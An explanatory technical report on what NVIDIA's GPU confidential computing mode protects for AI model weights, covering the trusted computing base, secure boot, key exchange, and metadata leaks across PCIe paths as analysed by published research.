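# What NVIDIA GPU confidential computing does and does not protect for model weights

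## What is GPU confidential computing, and why put model weights in it?

GPU confidential computing is an operating mode of NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most large AI models. NVIDIA designed it to hide the code and data on the chip from whoever operates the machine that houses it. The mode was introduced with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and continues in the two generations since, Blackwell and Rubin. NVIDIA lists model weights, training sets and users' prompts on its product page among the data that the mode protects.

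Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model with fairly standard software, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. They are also expensive to produce. VentureBeat, citing the research group Epoch AI, reported that frontier training costs have grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Yet the companies that train such models often run them on machines that belong to someone else, such as a cloud provider or a customer who wants the model in its own building. In an example from NVIDIA's page, Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises.

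### Where ordinary encryption runs out

Disk encryption protects the weights in storage, and TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, protects them on the network, but neither protects them while a processor is working on them. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) calls data in this state "data-in-use" and presents confidential computing as the way to close the gap. The gap exists because data must be in the GPU's memory as plaintext, that is, unencrypted, when the GPU processes it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the H100 from IBM Research and Ohio State University, describes this constraint.

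On an ordinary server, the operator can gain access to the model weights. The program that loads the model must first decrypt the weights file, so both the key and the decrypted weights pass through main memory. If the model's owner rents a virtual machine, the provider's hypervisor (the software that creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them) can read all of that memory. The weights then cross PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and devices such as GPUs, to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the GPU's package.

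GPU memory does not protect model weights by default. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) explains that PCIe maps a device's registers and memory into the computer's address space, so software can reach them with ordinary reads and writes. Gu and colleagues note that, outside confidential mode, administrators of the host machine can use this mapping to read and change GPU memory freely. They can therefore steal the weights with the privileges they already have, without breaking encryption or exploiting a bug.

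### Why a CPU enclave does not cover the GPU

Chip makers address the problem of an untrusted operator with the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated place to run code. The operator can start and stop it but is not supposed to be able to read or alter what happens inside. Older TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single program in what Intel called an enclave. NVIDIA's mode relies on a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), in which the CPU isolates a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. In both, each confidential VM has its own temporary key, which an engine in the CPU's memory controller uses to encrypt data written to the memory chips and decrypt it when it is read back.

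These protections are of little use unless the owner of the weights can verify remotely that they are switched on. The owner does this through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of its identity, firmware and settings, and the owner checks that statement before sending any secret.

Running the program that loads the model in a confidential VM does not protect the weights on an ordinary GPU, because the CPU's protection covers only the CPU package and the VM's private memory. This limit does little harm for disks and network cards, since the VM can encrypt its data before putting it in shared memory, and these devices can store or send the data without decrypting it. A GPU, however, has to compute on the unencrypted data. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) gives the example of a small program that multiplies two matrices on a GPU. An attacker with privileged access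 to the server can easily recover both matrices and their product, even if the program itself runs in a CPU enclave. In a language model, one of those matrices is a slice of the weights.

The GPU mode also depends on the confidential VM and, as Gu and colleagues put it, cannot operate independently. The VM holds the weights before the GPU does, and it runs NVIDIA's driver, which agrees with the GPU on the keys for traffic across PCIe. If the driver ran on an ordinary host, the host would have those keys and could decrypt the traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the mode requires an Intel CPU with TDX or an AMD CPU with SEV, and they recommend the SEV-SNP variant because it adds protection against memory tampering. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for container deployments, includes only SEV-SNP and TDX. In the Vera Rubin rack, by contrast, NVIDIA supplies the CPU too and counts it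 as part of the protected domain.

### Four possible thieves

NVIDIA built the mode mainly to protect against the host, meaning the operating system and hypervisor outside the confidential VM and the people who administer them. Gu and colleagues' threat model assumes a powerful host that can control the boot firmware and all attached devices, load different firmware onto the GPU, and move a GPU from one confidential VM to another. The host can also use the server's management controller, a small separate computer that gives technicians remote access to nearly everything in the machine.

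A person with physical access can do things that software cannot. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that PCIe analysers, which sit between the connector and the card and silently record the traffic between them, are common in the industry. NVIDIA promises to stop "basic" physical attacks but excludes "sophisticated" ones, so the protection depends heavily on which attacks count as basic.

Another tenant is a customer of the same provider whose work shares the hardware. Volos and colleagues describe how malicious code on a shared GPU could access another program's memory. The pass-through modes in NVIDIA's white paper assign each whole GPU to one VM, so the risk on the GPU comes mostly from the tenant who used it before or will use it next. On the CPU, other customers' VMs may be running at the same time.

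Confidential computing protects the weights from threats outside the confidential VM, not from code running inside it. A model-serving program with a bug, a poisoned software library or a researcher's own script would all run inside the VM, where the weights are readable by design. Gu and colleagues conclude that once an attacker has compromised the VM, the GPU's protection is effectively undermined too.

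### From research designs to whole racks

Graviton, the design by Volos and colleagues, limits the GPU driver's control over memory. In a normal machine the driver belongs to the host and has complete control of the GPU's memory, including the tables that determine which program can reach which part of it. Under Graviton the driver has to send every request for memory through the GPU's command processor, a component that already handles incoming work. The command processor records which protected program owns which memory and blocks everyone else. The designers also chose to trust the memory inside the GPU package because its wiring is extremely hard to tap, which avoided the overhead of encrypting it. NVIDIA later made the same choice. Since no outsider could change an NVIDIA chip, the team emulated the new hardware on existing cards, where protection reduced performance by 17 to 33 percent.

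HIX, designed by Jang and colleagues, leaves the GPU unmodified. It moves the driver into an SGX enclave and changes the CPU and PCIe hardware so that a hostile operating system cannot redirect traffic to the GPU after start-up. An emulated prototype ran 26 percent slower on average. Because the GPU is unmodified, HIX does not protect against an attacker who attaches equipment to the PCIe link or physically accesses the GPU's memory.

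Both designs needed changes to silicon that NVIDIA could make but academics could not. NVIDIA first tried a partial version on Ampere, the generation before Hopper, by adapting the protected memory in which its chips hold decoded films during playback. That version could hide data but not code, and it could not prevent either from being altered. Hopper introduced the full mode, the first commercial one according to Gu and colleagues. The white paper's version history dates early access to July 2023 and general release to February 2024.

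Blackwell added encryption on NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, for up to eight GPUs in one confidential VM. NVIDIA describes its Rubin racks as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026) dates their general availability on Oracle's cloud to 27 October 2026. Six days earlier, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets model developers run on dedicated servers at a third-party provider and manage the software themselves. 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the Canadian developer Cohere plans to build Confidential Bare Metal into its Model Vault service. Gu and colleagues measured only a single H100 attached to a confidential VM, because their machine did not support the multi-GPU mode. Their findings may not apply to later hardware, which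 could do better or worse.

Speed is no longer much of an argument against using confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that it reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 percent for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on a Blackwell Ultra system, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. The "98%" in the subtitle is therefore near the favourable end of NVIDIA's results.

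### A 140 GB model, from file to deletion

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, has 140 GB of weights. The H100s that Gu and colleagues used have 80 GB of memory each, so holding the model takes at least two. Two would leave 20 GB for everything else that has to be in memory while the model runs.

Confidential mode on Hopper requires more GPUs than that arithmetic suggests. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe one Hopper mode for a single GPU and another for all eight GPUs in a server, but none in between. A confidential VM that serves this model from H100s therefore needs all eight, each holding 17.5 GB of weights if the owner divides them evenly.

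Between the encrypted file and their deletion, the weights go through these stages:

1. The owner encrypts the file and keeps the key somewhere else. The operator's disks hold only ciphertext.
2. The host puts the GPUs into confidential mode, resets them so that the setting takes effect, and starts the confidential VM. The driver inside the VM and the firmware on each GPU agree on fresh session keys.
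3. The CPU and the GPUs produce their attestation reports, and a verifier that the owner trusts checks them.
4. If the reports pass, a key broker, a service that guards the owner's keys, sends the file's decryption key into the VM's protected memory. Up to this point, as NVIDIA describes the procedure, the model stays encrypted.
5. Software in the VM decrypts the file. That software can now read the weights, while the CPU keeps the VM's memory closed to the host.
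6. The VM encrypts the weights again, this time under the session keys, and places them in a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary shared memory that the host can see. The GPUs fetch the ciphertext from there across PCIe.
7. Each GPU decrypts its share into a protected region of its HBM. The weights lie there as plaintext for as long as the model is in service, which may be months.
8. While the model runs, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, and Hopper's eight-GPU mode does not.
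9. At shutdown the GPUs wipe their memory before anyone else can use them, and the hardware destroys the session keys. The encrypted file is still on the operator's disk, unreadable without the owner's key.

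## Whom must the owner of the weights trust, and which attacks does NVIDIA promise to stop?

The weights are only as safe as the weakest component that handles them or their keys. Together, these components are called the trusted computing base (TCB). On an ordinary rented server, the TCB includes the operator and all of the operator's software. Confidential mode is designed to remove the operator from the TCB, but six layers remain, and NVIDIA is responsible for four of them. "Guest" in the table means the software inside the confidential VM.

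| Layer | Who supplies it | Can outsiders read the code? |
|---|---|---|
| CPU silicon and its security firmware | Intel or AMD | The silicon design is proprietary; Google has reviewed Intel TDX and AMD's security firmware |
| Guest firmware, kernel and applications | The owner, operating-system vendors, sometimes the cloud provider | Depends on what the owner runs; Linux is open source |
| Kernel driver for the GPU | NVIDIA | Yes |
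| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | NVIDIA | No |
| The GPU's own processors and their firmware | NVIDIA | No |
| Keys that sign firmware and device certificates | NVIDIA | There is no code to read, only secrets to keep |

### What stays on the list

A flaw in the CPU's protection of the VM can expose the weights before they reach the GPU. Outside specialists have at least examined this protection. Gu and colleagues cite two reviews from Google, one of AMD's secure processor in 2022 and one of Intel TDX in 2023.

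The guest is the part the owner controls most, but not always completely. *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), describes an example on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A small hypervisor runs inside the confidential VM, beneath the customer's kernel, and gives the kernel a virtual security chip. AMD's hardware measures the hypervisor's code, so the customer can check which version is running. But the customer still has to trust software from the cloud provider, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

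NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, but not of the main parts of CUDA, its platform for running general-purpose programs on GPUs. Model-serving software uses CUDA to move weights to the GPU, so closed-source code handles the weights while they are still plaintext in the VM. Gu and colleagues observed the CUDA driver collecting encryption keys and calling OpenSSL, an open-source cryptography library, but could not follow most of what it did in between.

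The GPU's firmware is harder still to inspect. In *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, the first version of the company's white paper, Nertney (2023) writes that NVIDIA writes and signs all of the firmware. He adds that NVIDIA began encrypting firmware when it introduced the T4, an earlier GPU, to make it harder for attackers to look for vulnerabilities. The encryption also hinders independent reviewers. In the 2025 version, Nertney and Mandakolathur name formal verification (mathematical proof that a design meets its specification) as part of the foundation for a root of trust, but they do not say which components NVIDIA has verified this way.

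The owner must trust that NVIDIA's signing keys won't be misused, because the GPU relies on NVIDIA's signature to decide which firmware to accept. Someone who stole the relevant key, or forced NVIDIA to use it, could make firmware that copies the weights out, and the GPU would run it. Attestation might not catch this, because NVIDIA also supplies the reference values that a verifier compares the firmware against. NVIDIA also burns a unique private identity key into each H100 at the factory. Nertney writes that NVIDIA destroys all other copies of this key, but customers can't check this.

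### What drops out

The hypervisor, the host operating system and the management controller should all no longer be in the TCB, even though they still help manage the GPU. The hypervisor assigns the GPU to a VM and resets it between customers, and either the host or the management controller can choose the mode in which the GPU next starts.

In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks the host from most control registers and from the memory that holds the weights. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU also closes every management path that could reach a customer's data, leaving only anonymous information about the card's health. It disables JTAG, a debugging interface found on many chips, for the same reason. If these protections work, the operator can still interrupt the model but cannot read its weights.

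### The processors that guard the GPU

Several small processors inside the GPU enforce these restrictions, and NVIDIA has published little about them. When a developer asked about two of them in *About CE and SEC2*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, the company replied that these were internal names and that it did not document them further. Gu and colleagues inferred the processors' roles by modifying the open-source driver to record its exchanges with the GPU and comparing the results with NVIDIA's talk, patents and published papers.

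The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first, running from read-only memory on the chip as soon as the GPU has power. Its job is to make sure that the firmware loaded after it is genuine.

The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's resources and initialises the hardware. It communicates only with the kernel driver in the guest, which negotiates encryption keys with it.

NVIDIA designed SEC2, the Secure Processor, specifically for confidential computing. It can decrypt data and check signatures, but it cannot encrypt. Gu and colleagues found evidence that SEC2 creates the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that the host and other devices cannot read. SEC2 also wipes memory that programs no longer need. Unlike GSP, it takes commands from user programs as well as from the kernel driver.

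The copy engines move large blocks of data, including the weights. They decrypt data on its way into the protected region and encrypt it on its way out. Each H100 exposes eight logical copy engines to software, and these control the physical engines that move the data.

NVIDIA's own accounts differ on which processor does the most sensitive work, including attestation. According to Gu and colleagues' report of the 2023 talk, FSP sets up confidential mode and performs attestation. In NVIDIA's 2023 patent application, *Confidential computing using parallel processors with code and data protection*, SEC2 performs attestation and is the only component with access to the GPU's private key. In another forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically...*, an NVIDIA engineer wrote that a partition of GSP signs the attestation messages.

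Gu and colleagues think the disagreement makes no difference to security, because FSP and SEC2 are both inside the trusted boundary. They suspect that NVIDIA moved functions from one to the other as the design evolved. The owner does have to trust NVIDIA in every version, but a bug in the processor that guards the identity key would be easier to reach if that processor is SEC2, because user programs in the VM can send commands to SEC2 but not to GSP.

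### From power-on to running firmware

Secure boot is the process by which each piece of firmware checks the next before letting it run. It has to begin with something that nothing else checks, called the root of trust. On Hopper, the sequence is roughly as follows:

1. On boards that have one, a separate Microchip controller starts before the GPU's own processors. It controls the flash memory that stores firmware, and it authenticates FSP's firmware.
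2. FSP starts from its read-only code and authenticates the same firmware again.
3. The driver in the VM waits for FSP to finish. It then puts two more firmware images in shared memory and sends FSP the address of the first, along with a hash, a signature and a public key.
4. FSP copies that first image, a small loader, and checks its signature. If the check passes, FSP starts the loader.
5. The loader copies the larger image, GSP's resource manager, into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.
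6. GSP begins negotiating keys with the driver. It also starts SEC2, though this happens inside the GPU, where outsiders cannot observe it.

Several sources provide fairly good evidence for this sequence. The engineer in the forum thread gave the overall order, including the double check on FSP's firmware. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the driver's part from the driver's source code. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, was written for developers of the open-source nova-core driver and describes the same order from FSP to the loader to the resource manager.

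With the double check, a faulty or malicious Microchip controller should not be enough by itself to get unsigned firmware onto FSP, because FSP's read-only code would still reject it.

FSP also needs to copy each image before checking it, because the images begin in shared memory, which the host can change at any moment. If FSP checked an image there and copied it afterwards, the host could replace it between the two steps.

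The driver sends FSP the public key for checking the firmware's signature. Anyone can create a key pair and sign their own firmware with it, so FSP must also confirm that the key belongs to NVIDIA. The Linux kernel documentation does not explain how it does this, although Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

GPUs after Hopper may boot differently. The Linux kernel documentation describes the same FSP sequence for Hopper and Blackwell, which doesn't involve SEC2. But Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's driver that SEC2 can also start GSP on Blackwell and later chips. If so, an analysis of Hopper's boot process would not fully cover Blackwell.

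Secure boot verifies who signed the firmware, but not whether it has bugs, so an old version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature. NVIDIA can revoke such versions, and Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud say that an attestation report covers the fuses that control revocation. Once the firmware has loaded, hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset.

### Why so much depends on the driver

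The kernel driver in the guest and GSP agree on a master secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard method that keeps the secret from anyone listening. The host can relay every message without learning the secret. The driver and the GPU then use the master secret to derive all the session keys that protect traffic between them.

An attacker who takes over the driver or the guest kernel can read the master secret from the guest's memory, without breaking any encryption. The VM also has full privileges to configure the GPU, so Gu and colleagues treat it as a critical part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

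The kernel driver passes some of the keys to the CUDA user-mode driver, which runs inside each program that uses the GPU. Gu and colleagues list 44 session keys for the H100, of which 18 are for user-mode code. Sixteen of those 18 are for the eight copy engines, one for each transfer direction on each engine, and the other two are for SEC2.

Giving programs keys is reasonable for speed, since they can then encrypt their own data without going through the kernel each time, but it means ordinary programs hold live keys. In the patent application, NVIDIA also allows all user-mode programs in one VM to share a key, to save key storage. The encryption is meant to protect the VM from the host and should not be relied on to protect programs in the VM from each other.

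The GPU is designed to stop a second driver from taking over an existing session. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that in confidential mode the driver can load only once per GPU boot. After the VM and its driver exit, the GPU stays locked until a reset, which wipes its memory and keys. Without this rule, a host could shut down the owner's VM, attach the GPU to a VM of its own and negotiate new keys while the weights were still in memory.

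### What NVIDIA promises to stop

A threat model is a list of the attacks that a design undertakes to stop and those that it leaves out. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, dated August 2025, puts these attacks in scope:

- Software attacks, such as a hypervisor trying to read memory that belongs to the VM or the GPU.
- Basic physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the PCIe link to record traffic.
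- Software rollback, which means going back to an older version of the software, for example one with a known flaw.
- Cryptographic attacks, which target the encryption itself.
- Data rollback and replay, in which the attacker records a valid encrypted message and sends it again later.

It puts two kinds of attack out of scope: sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service.

NVIDIA does not promise to stop denial of service, but this exclusion does little harm to the owner of the weights. An operator who cuts the power takes the model offline but learns nothing about its weights, and the keys disappear when the GPU resets.

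The exclusion for physical attacks is more important, and its boundary is vague. The white paper's clearest statement is the goal that interposers, which are devices inserted into a connection to listen in, should get no data or code from PCIe or DDR memory. DDR is the computer's main memory and is attached to the CPU, so NVIDIA cannot meet that half of the goal by itself. Nertney and Mandakolathur leave protecting the VM's memory to the CPU vendors. If someone with an interposer defeats Intel's or AMD's memory encryption, the weights can leak even if the GPU has no flaw.

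At the other extreme, Gu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who opens the chip's package to probe its internal connections or its HBM. They consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Many attacks fall between recording PCIe traffic and opening the package. One is fault injection, which disturbs a chip, often through its power supply, to try to make it skip a security check. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list countermeasures against fault injection among Hopper's features, but the white paper does not classify the attack as in or out of scope.

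Neither list includes side channels as a general class, though the white paper describes some defences against them. Malicious code inside the guest is not listed either, which fits NVIDIA's goals of stopping the *host* from reading or altering what is in the VM. NVIDIA itself is also absent, as one would expect, because the design assumes that it is honest and keeps its keys safe.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

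Nertney's 2023 version has the same two lists, and the patent application has nearly the same in-scope attacks, but the surrounding details differ.

In 2023, Nertney gave PCIe and NVLink as examples of connections that an attacker might tap, and described encrypted transfers between GPUs over NVLink. The 2025 version mentions only PCIe in that passage, and its description of Hopper's eight-GPU mode says that NVLink traffic is unencrypted. This contradicts the older statement, which the 2025 version keeps, that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. An owner should rely on the description of that mode, since it is more precise and less favourable to NVIDIA.

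The CPU requirements also changed. The 2023 version required SEV-SNP on AMD processors and listed Arm's equivalent technology. The 2025 version omits Arm and only recommends SEV-SNP, although a later passage says that confidential computing relies on SEV-SNP or TDX. Treating SEV-SNP as a requirement is still the safest choice for protecting weights.

NVIDIA also narrowed the options for assigning GPUs to a VM. Nertney described giving a VM one GPU, several GPUs or part of one, while Nertney and Mandakolathur describe only whole GPUs. However, the 2023 document came with a warning that early releases might not support everything in it, and NVIDIA advised developers to use those releases only with representative data and code rather than real data and code.

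### Off, on and DevTools

These promises apply only when the GPU is in CC-On mode, which activates all the protections. CC-On also disables the GPU's performance counters, which record the chip's activity in detail and could help an attacker infer what it is doing. In CC-Off mode, the GPU works like any other, without confidential computing's encryption or firewalls.

CC-DevTools is for developers who need those counters to find out why a program is slow. Both versions of the white paper describe it as CC-On with the counters available and encryption still active. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides, however, the protections are off, and the driver merely uses the same paths as in CC-On. The patent application also allows protections to be disabled in the developer mode. Until NVIDIA resolves the contradiction, the owner should assume that CC-DevTools does not protect weights.

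The untrusted host chooses the mode by writing a setting to a small memory chip attached to the GPU. The setting takes effect only after a reset, so the host cannot turn off the protections while the model is running. The host also should not be able to restart the GPU in CC-Off mode and read data left in its memory, because the firmware wipes the memory before it reopens access over PCIe.

The host can still start the GPU in a mode other than CC-On. The attestation report records which of the three modes is active, so the owner can set the key broker to release the decryption key only if the report shows CC-On.

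## How do the weights get from the CPU to the GPU, and what can the host see?

The GPU cannot read the decrypted weights directly from the confidential VM's private memory, because Intel's and AMD's CPUs let devices access only the pages that a VM has marked as shared. The host can read those pages too, so NVIDIA's driver encrypts the weights again and passes them through a bounce buffer in shared memory.

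### One block of weights, step by step

The second encryption uses AES-GCM, a standard method that also secures much of the web's traffic. It takes the data, a 256-bit secret key and a 96-bit number called the initialization vector (IV), which must be different for every message. It produces ciphertext of the same length as the data and a short authentication tag. Someone without the key cannot read the ciphertext, and if anyone changes it, the tag will almost certainly no longer match.

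A block of weights makes the journey as follows:

1. The model-serving program asks CUDA to copy the block to the GPU. The block is still plaintext in the VM's private memory.
2. CUDA's user-mode driver encrypts the block on the CPU with one of the session keys.
3. The driver writes the ciphertext and its tag to the bounce buffer, where the host can read or change both.
4. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches them across PCIe.
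5. The copy engine computes its own tag from the ciphertext and compares the two. If they differ, the transfer fails with an error.
6. If they match, the copy engine writes the decrypted block into the compute protected region.

The tag prevents the host from altering the weights unnoticed, but it cannot by itself prevent a replay. The host could still feed the GPU one layer's weights twice and corrupt the model. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that both ends count messages and advance the IV with each one. The GPU uses its own count and ignores any number that arrives with the message, so it checks a replayed block under a different IV from the one used to encrypt it, and the tag comparison fails. The same check should catch a block that the host delivers out of order.

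Secrecy also depends on the IV. AES-GCM turns the key and the IV into a stream of random-looking bits, S, and combines it with the plaintext P by the XOR operation: C = P ⊕ S. If the driver ever used the same key and IV for two blocks, the streams would cancel out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An eavesdropper who knew one of the blocks, perhaps because it came from a public model, could then compute the other.

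Gu and colleagues report that all channels on the same copy engine share keys but keep their own counters, so two channels must never arrive at the same IV. They do not explain how NVIDIA ensures this, but the usual solution is to reserve part of the IV for a channel number. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes for the 580 driver that applications in Hopper's eight-GPU mode will crash if the IVs run out. A counter that used all 96 bits of the IV would last about 2.5 trillion years at a billion messages a second, so the counter presumably uses only some of them.

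Nertney and Mandakolathur write in the white paper that NVIDIA's software replaces encryption keys automatically, but NVIDIA says in release notes from the same month that neither the single-GPU mode on Blackwell nor the eight-GPU mode on Hopper supports this. In the eight-GPU mode, the owner has to shut down the VM and start it again to get new keys. NVIDIA warns that an attacker with superuser access could meanwhile collect ciphertext and try to break it.

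That risk is very small for a single load of the weights. Cryptographers often measure it by how much better than chance an attacker could tell the ciphertext from random noise. For AES, this advantage is at most about n²/2¹²⁹ after n 16-byte blocks. The 140 GB example has 8.75 billion blocks, so the advantage is at most about 1 in 10¹⁹ even if one key encrypts them all. Recovering the weights would be much harder than telling the ciphertext from noise.

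### Where the 44 keys come from

All 44 keys come from a Diffie-Hellman exchange between the kernel driver and the GPU System Processor (GSP). The exchange uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating a device and opening a secure session with it.

Diffie-Hellman alone does not stop a host from running one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, then decrypting and re-encrypting everything that passes between them. To prevent this, the VM has to verify that it shares its secret with a genuine GPU, so the encryption is only as trustworthy as the attestation. A large enough quantum computer could also break ordinary Diffie-Hellman, so a host that recorded both the exchange and the encrypted weights today might be able to decrypt them years later, although the weights would probably be worth less by then.

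Gu and colleagues list these keys for the H100:

| Engine | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Commands and replies (2), small memory transfers in each direction (2), two kinds of memory-fault report (2) |
| SEC2 | 6 | One encryption key and one signing key each for user programs, kernel drivers and memory wiping |
| Copy engines | 32 | 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 privilege levels (user and kernel) |

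The weights are probably encrypted with the copy engines' eight user-level keys for CPU-to-GPU traffic. Separate keys prevent the host from passing off a message recorded on one path as valid on another. They do not help if someone breaks into the VM and steals the master secret.

At least one of the 44 keys seems to be unused. Gu and colleagues found that the driver signs its memory-wiping commands but never encrypts them, even though an encryption key for them exists. They suspect NVIDIA plans to use the key later.

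### What 271,000 encrypted pieces reveal

A large transfer does not fit in one bounce buffer, so the driver splits it up. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured pieces of about 517 KB, though for traffic from the GPU to the CPU. If weights travel in pieces of the same size, the number of pieces in the 140 GB example is:

140,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 517,000 bytes ≈ 271,000

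Each of the eight H100s would receive about 34,000 of them.

An eavesdropper can count these pieces, measure them and record when each one passes. AES-GCM does not hide length, so their total length reveals the size of the weights. A total of 140 GB suggests 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, or 140 billion at 1 byte. The timing shows when the owner loads or restarts the model, and later when the model is busy.

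The sizes might also reveal how many layers the model has and how wide they are. If the program copies one matrix at a time, a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 two-byte numbers would appear as 259 full pieces and a smaller one, and the layers would appear as a sequence of such groups. Gu and colleagues did not test this. A competitor might find the information useful, but nobody could run the model with it because it contains none of the weights.

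Without encryption, an attacker in the same position on the PCIe link can steal a model. In the Hermes attack, published in 2021, Zhu and colleagues recorded unencrypted PCIe traffic and rebuilt neural networks that were as accurate as the originals. DeepSniffer, a 2020 attack by Hu and colleagues, used hints from memory and bus traffic to work out a model's architecture. Gu and colleagues cite both and write that encryption makes such attacks "more challenging". It probably hinders Hermes more, because Hermes had to read the parameters, which AES-GCM hides, while an attack that looks only for patterns in the traffic may still get useful information.

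### Six paths across PCIe

The weights are not the only thing that crosses the link. The driver also has to send the GPU commands, receive replies and track which jobs have finished. Gu and colleagues used their modified drivers to trace this traffic on an H100, and they read the shared memory that holds the commands from the hypervisor, which is where a malicious operator would be. They identified six paths:

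| Path | What it carries | What the host can see | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to GSP | The driver's requests and GSP's replies | Queue pointers and message headers | Metadata leaks | Host may be able to reorder, repeat or skip commands |
| Memory transfers through GSP | Small reads and writes of GPU memory | How long each transfer takes | Transfer size may leak | No problem found |
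| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | A pointer that moves after each fault | Low-risk leak | No problem found |
| Unified Virtual Memory | Page moves and page-table updates | SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals | Metadata leaks | Host may redirect SEC2, but SEC2 checks signatures |
| Memory wiping | Orders to erase freed memory | The orders and their completion signals | Commands leak | Host may be able to fake completion signals |
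| CUDA | Weights, users' data and GPU programs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

None of the tests recovered weights. The leaks exposed only metadata. The team inferred possible integrity problems from the design but did not carry out any attacks that exploit them.

The team used NVIDIA's software development kit to decode 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to GSP. The driver encrypts each command's contents but leaves its header in plaintext. The header includes a sequence number, a checksum and a count of the queue slots the message fills. When a message fills more than one slot, that count is enough to guess the command type with high accuracy. The team also showed that a host can find these queues in the machine's memory because the table listing their addresses has a recognisable form.

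More seriously, the host can change the pointers that mark the next message to read or write. Gu and colleagues write that this could make GSP process commands in the wrong order, repeat them or miss some. The attacker could not forge a command without the key. If GSP counts its messages as the copy engines do, a repeated command should fail its tag check, causing an error instead of a hidden change. Gu and colleagues leave this question unresolved.

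When the driver needs to read or write a small amount of GPU memory, it asks GSP to make the transfer. The team logged all 4,394 of these transfers over the life of one VM: 453 reads and 3,941 writes, ranging from 8 to 4,096 bytes. Transfers of up to 256 bytes all took roughly the same time, because most of it was the fixed overhead of the request. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so someone watching the command queue could use timing to tell large transfers from small ones.

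This reveals very little about the weights. Even if all 4,394 transfers had been the largest size, they would have moved only 18 MB, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs thousands of times more. Gu and colleagues recommend that NVIDIA make every request take the same time or add random delays.

NVIDIA redesigned the path for Unified Virtual Memory, a feature that moves pages between CPU and GPU memory as programs need them. Weights may also take this path if the model-serving program uses this feature. Normally the CPU and GPU share work queues in plaintext. In confidential mode, SEC2 first checks a set of signed commands and uses them to set up 16 pairs of protected channels, whose queues sit inside the GPU's protected region. The driver then sends each job as ciphertext, and a copy engine decrypts it in that region before running it.

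SEC2's own queue still has to start in shared memory, where nothing encrypts or signs its pointers. The host could point SEC2 at a list of commands the host wrote, but SEC2 should reject them because the host does not have the signing key.

Semaphores, which here are small numbers in memory that the GPU changes to signal to the driver that a job is done, are harder to protect. SEC2 cannot encrypt, so it writes its semaphores as plaintext, and the host can alter them. During memory wiping, the host might therefore cause the driver to treat old data as erased when SEC2 has not erased it.

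A false signal would probably have limited consequences for the weights. The old data would remain in the protected region, and the signal would not give the host access to it. The wipe at GPU reset is a separate process. The danger is greater if untrusted software in the same VM later receives memory that still contains weights.

Gu and colleagues wrote a program that deliberately triggered memory faults, then tracked the resulting error reports. The GSP encrypts each report before it leaves the GPU, but the host can see a pointer move when a new report arrives. The team considers the risk low because faults are rare.

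### The path that nobody outside NVIDIA has inspected

The weights normally travel on the CUDA path, the only path that Gu and colleagues could not assess. After the kernel driver hands over the keys, it plays little part in the transfers, and closed-source code does the rest. The researchers recorded CUDA's calls to OpenSSL and matched the keys that CUDA used to those from the SPDM session. They present the rest of their account, including how CUDA encrypts the weights and stages them for a copy engine, as reasoned speculation.

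The evidence that CUDA encrypts the weights is still fairly good. NVIDIA describes the same process, CUDA fetches keys made for it, and Asad and Grunseid observed OpenSSL processing amounts of data that closely matched the amounts moved in large transfers. Outsiders have not established that CUDA does this correctly every time, for instance that it never reuses an IV. Someone who controls a test server could check part of this by loading a known model and searching shared memory for its weights. Finding nothing would rule out plaintext weights in the places searched, but not subtler encryption mistakes.

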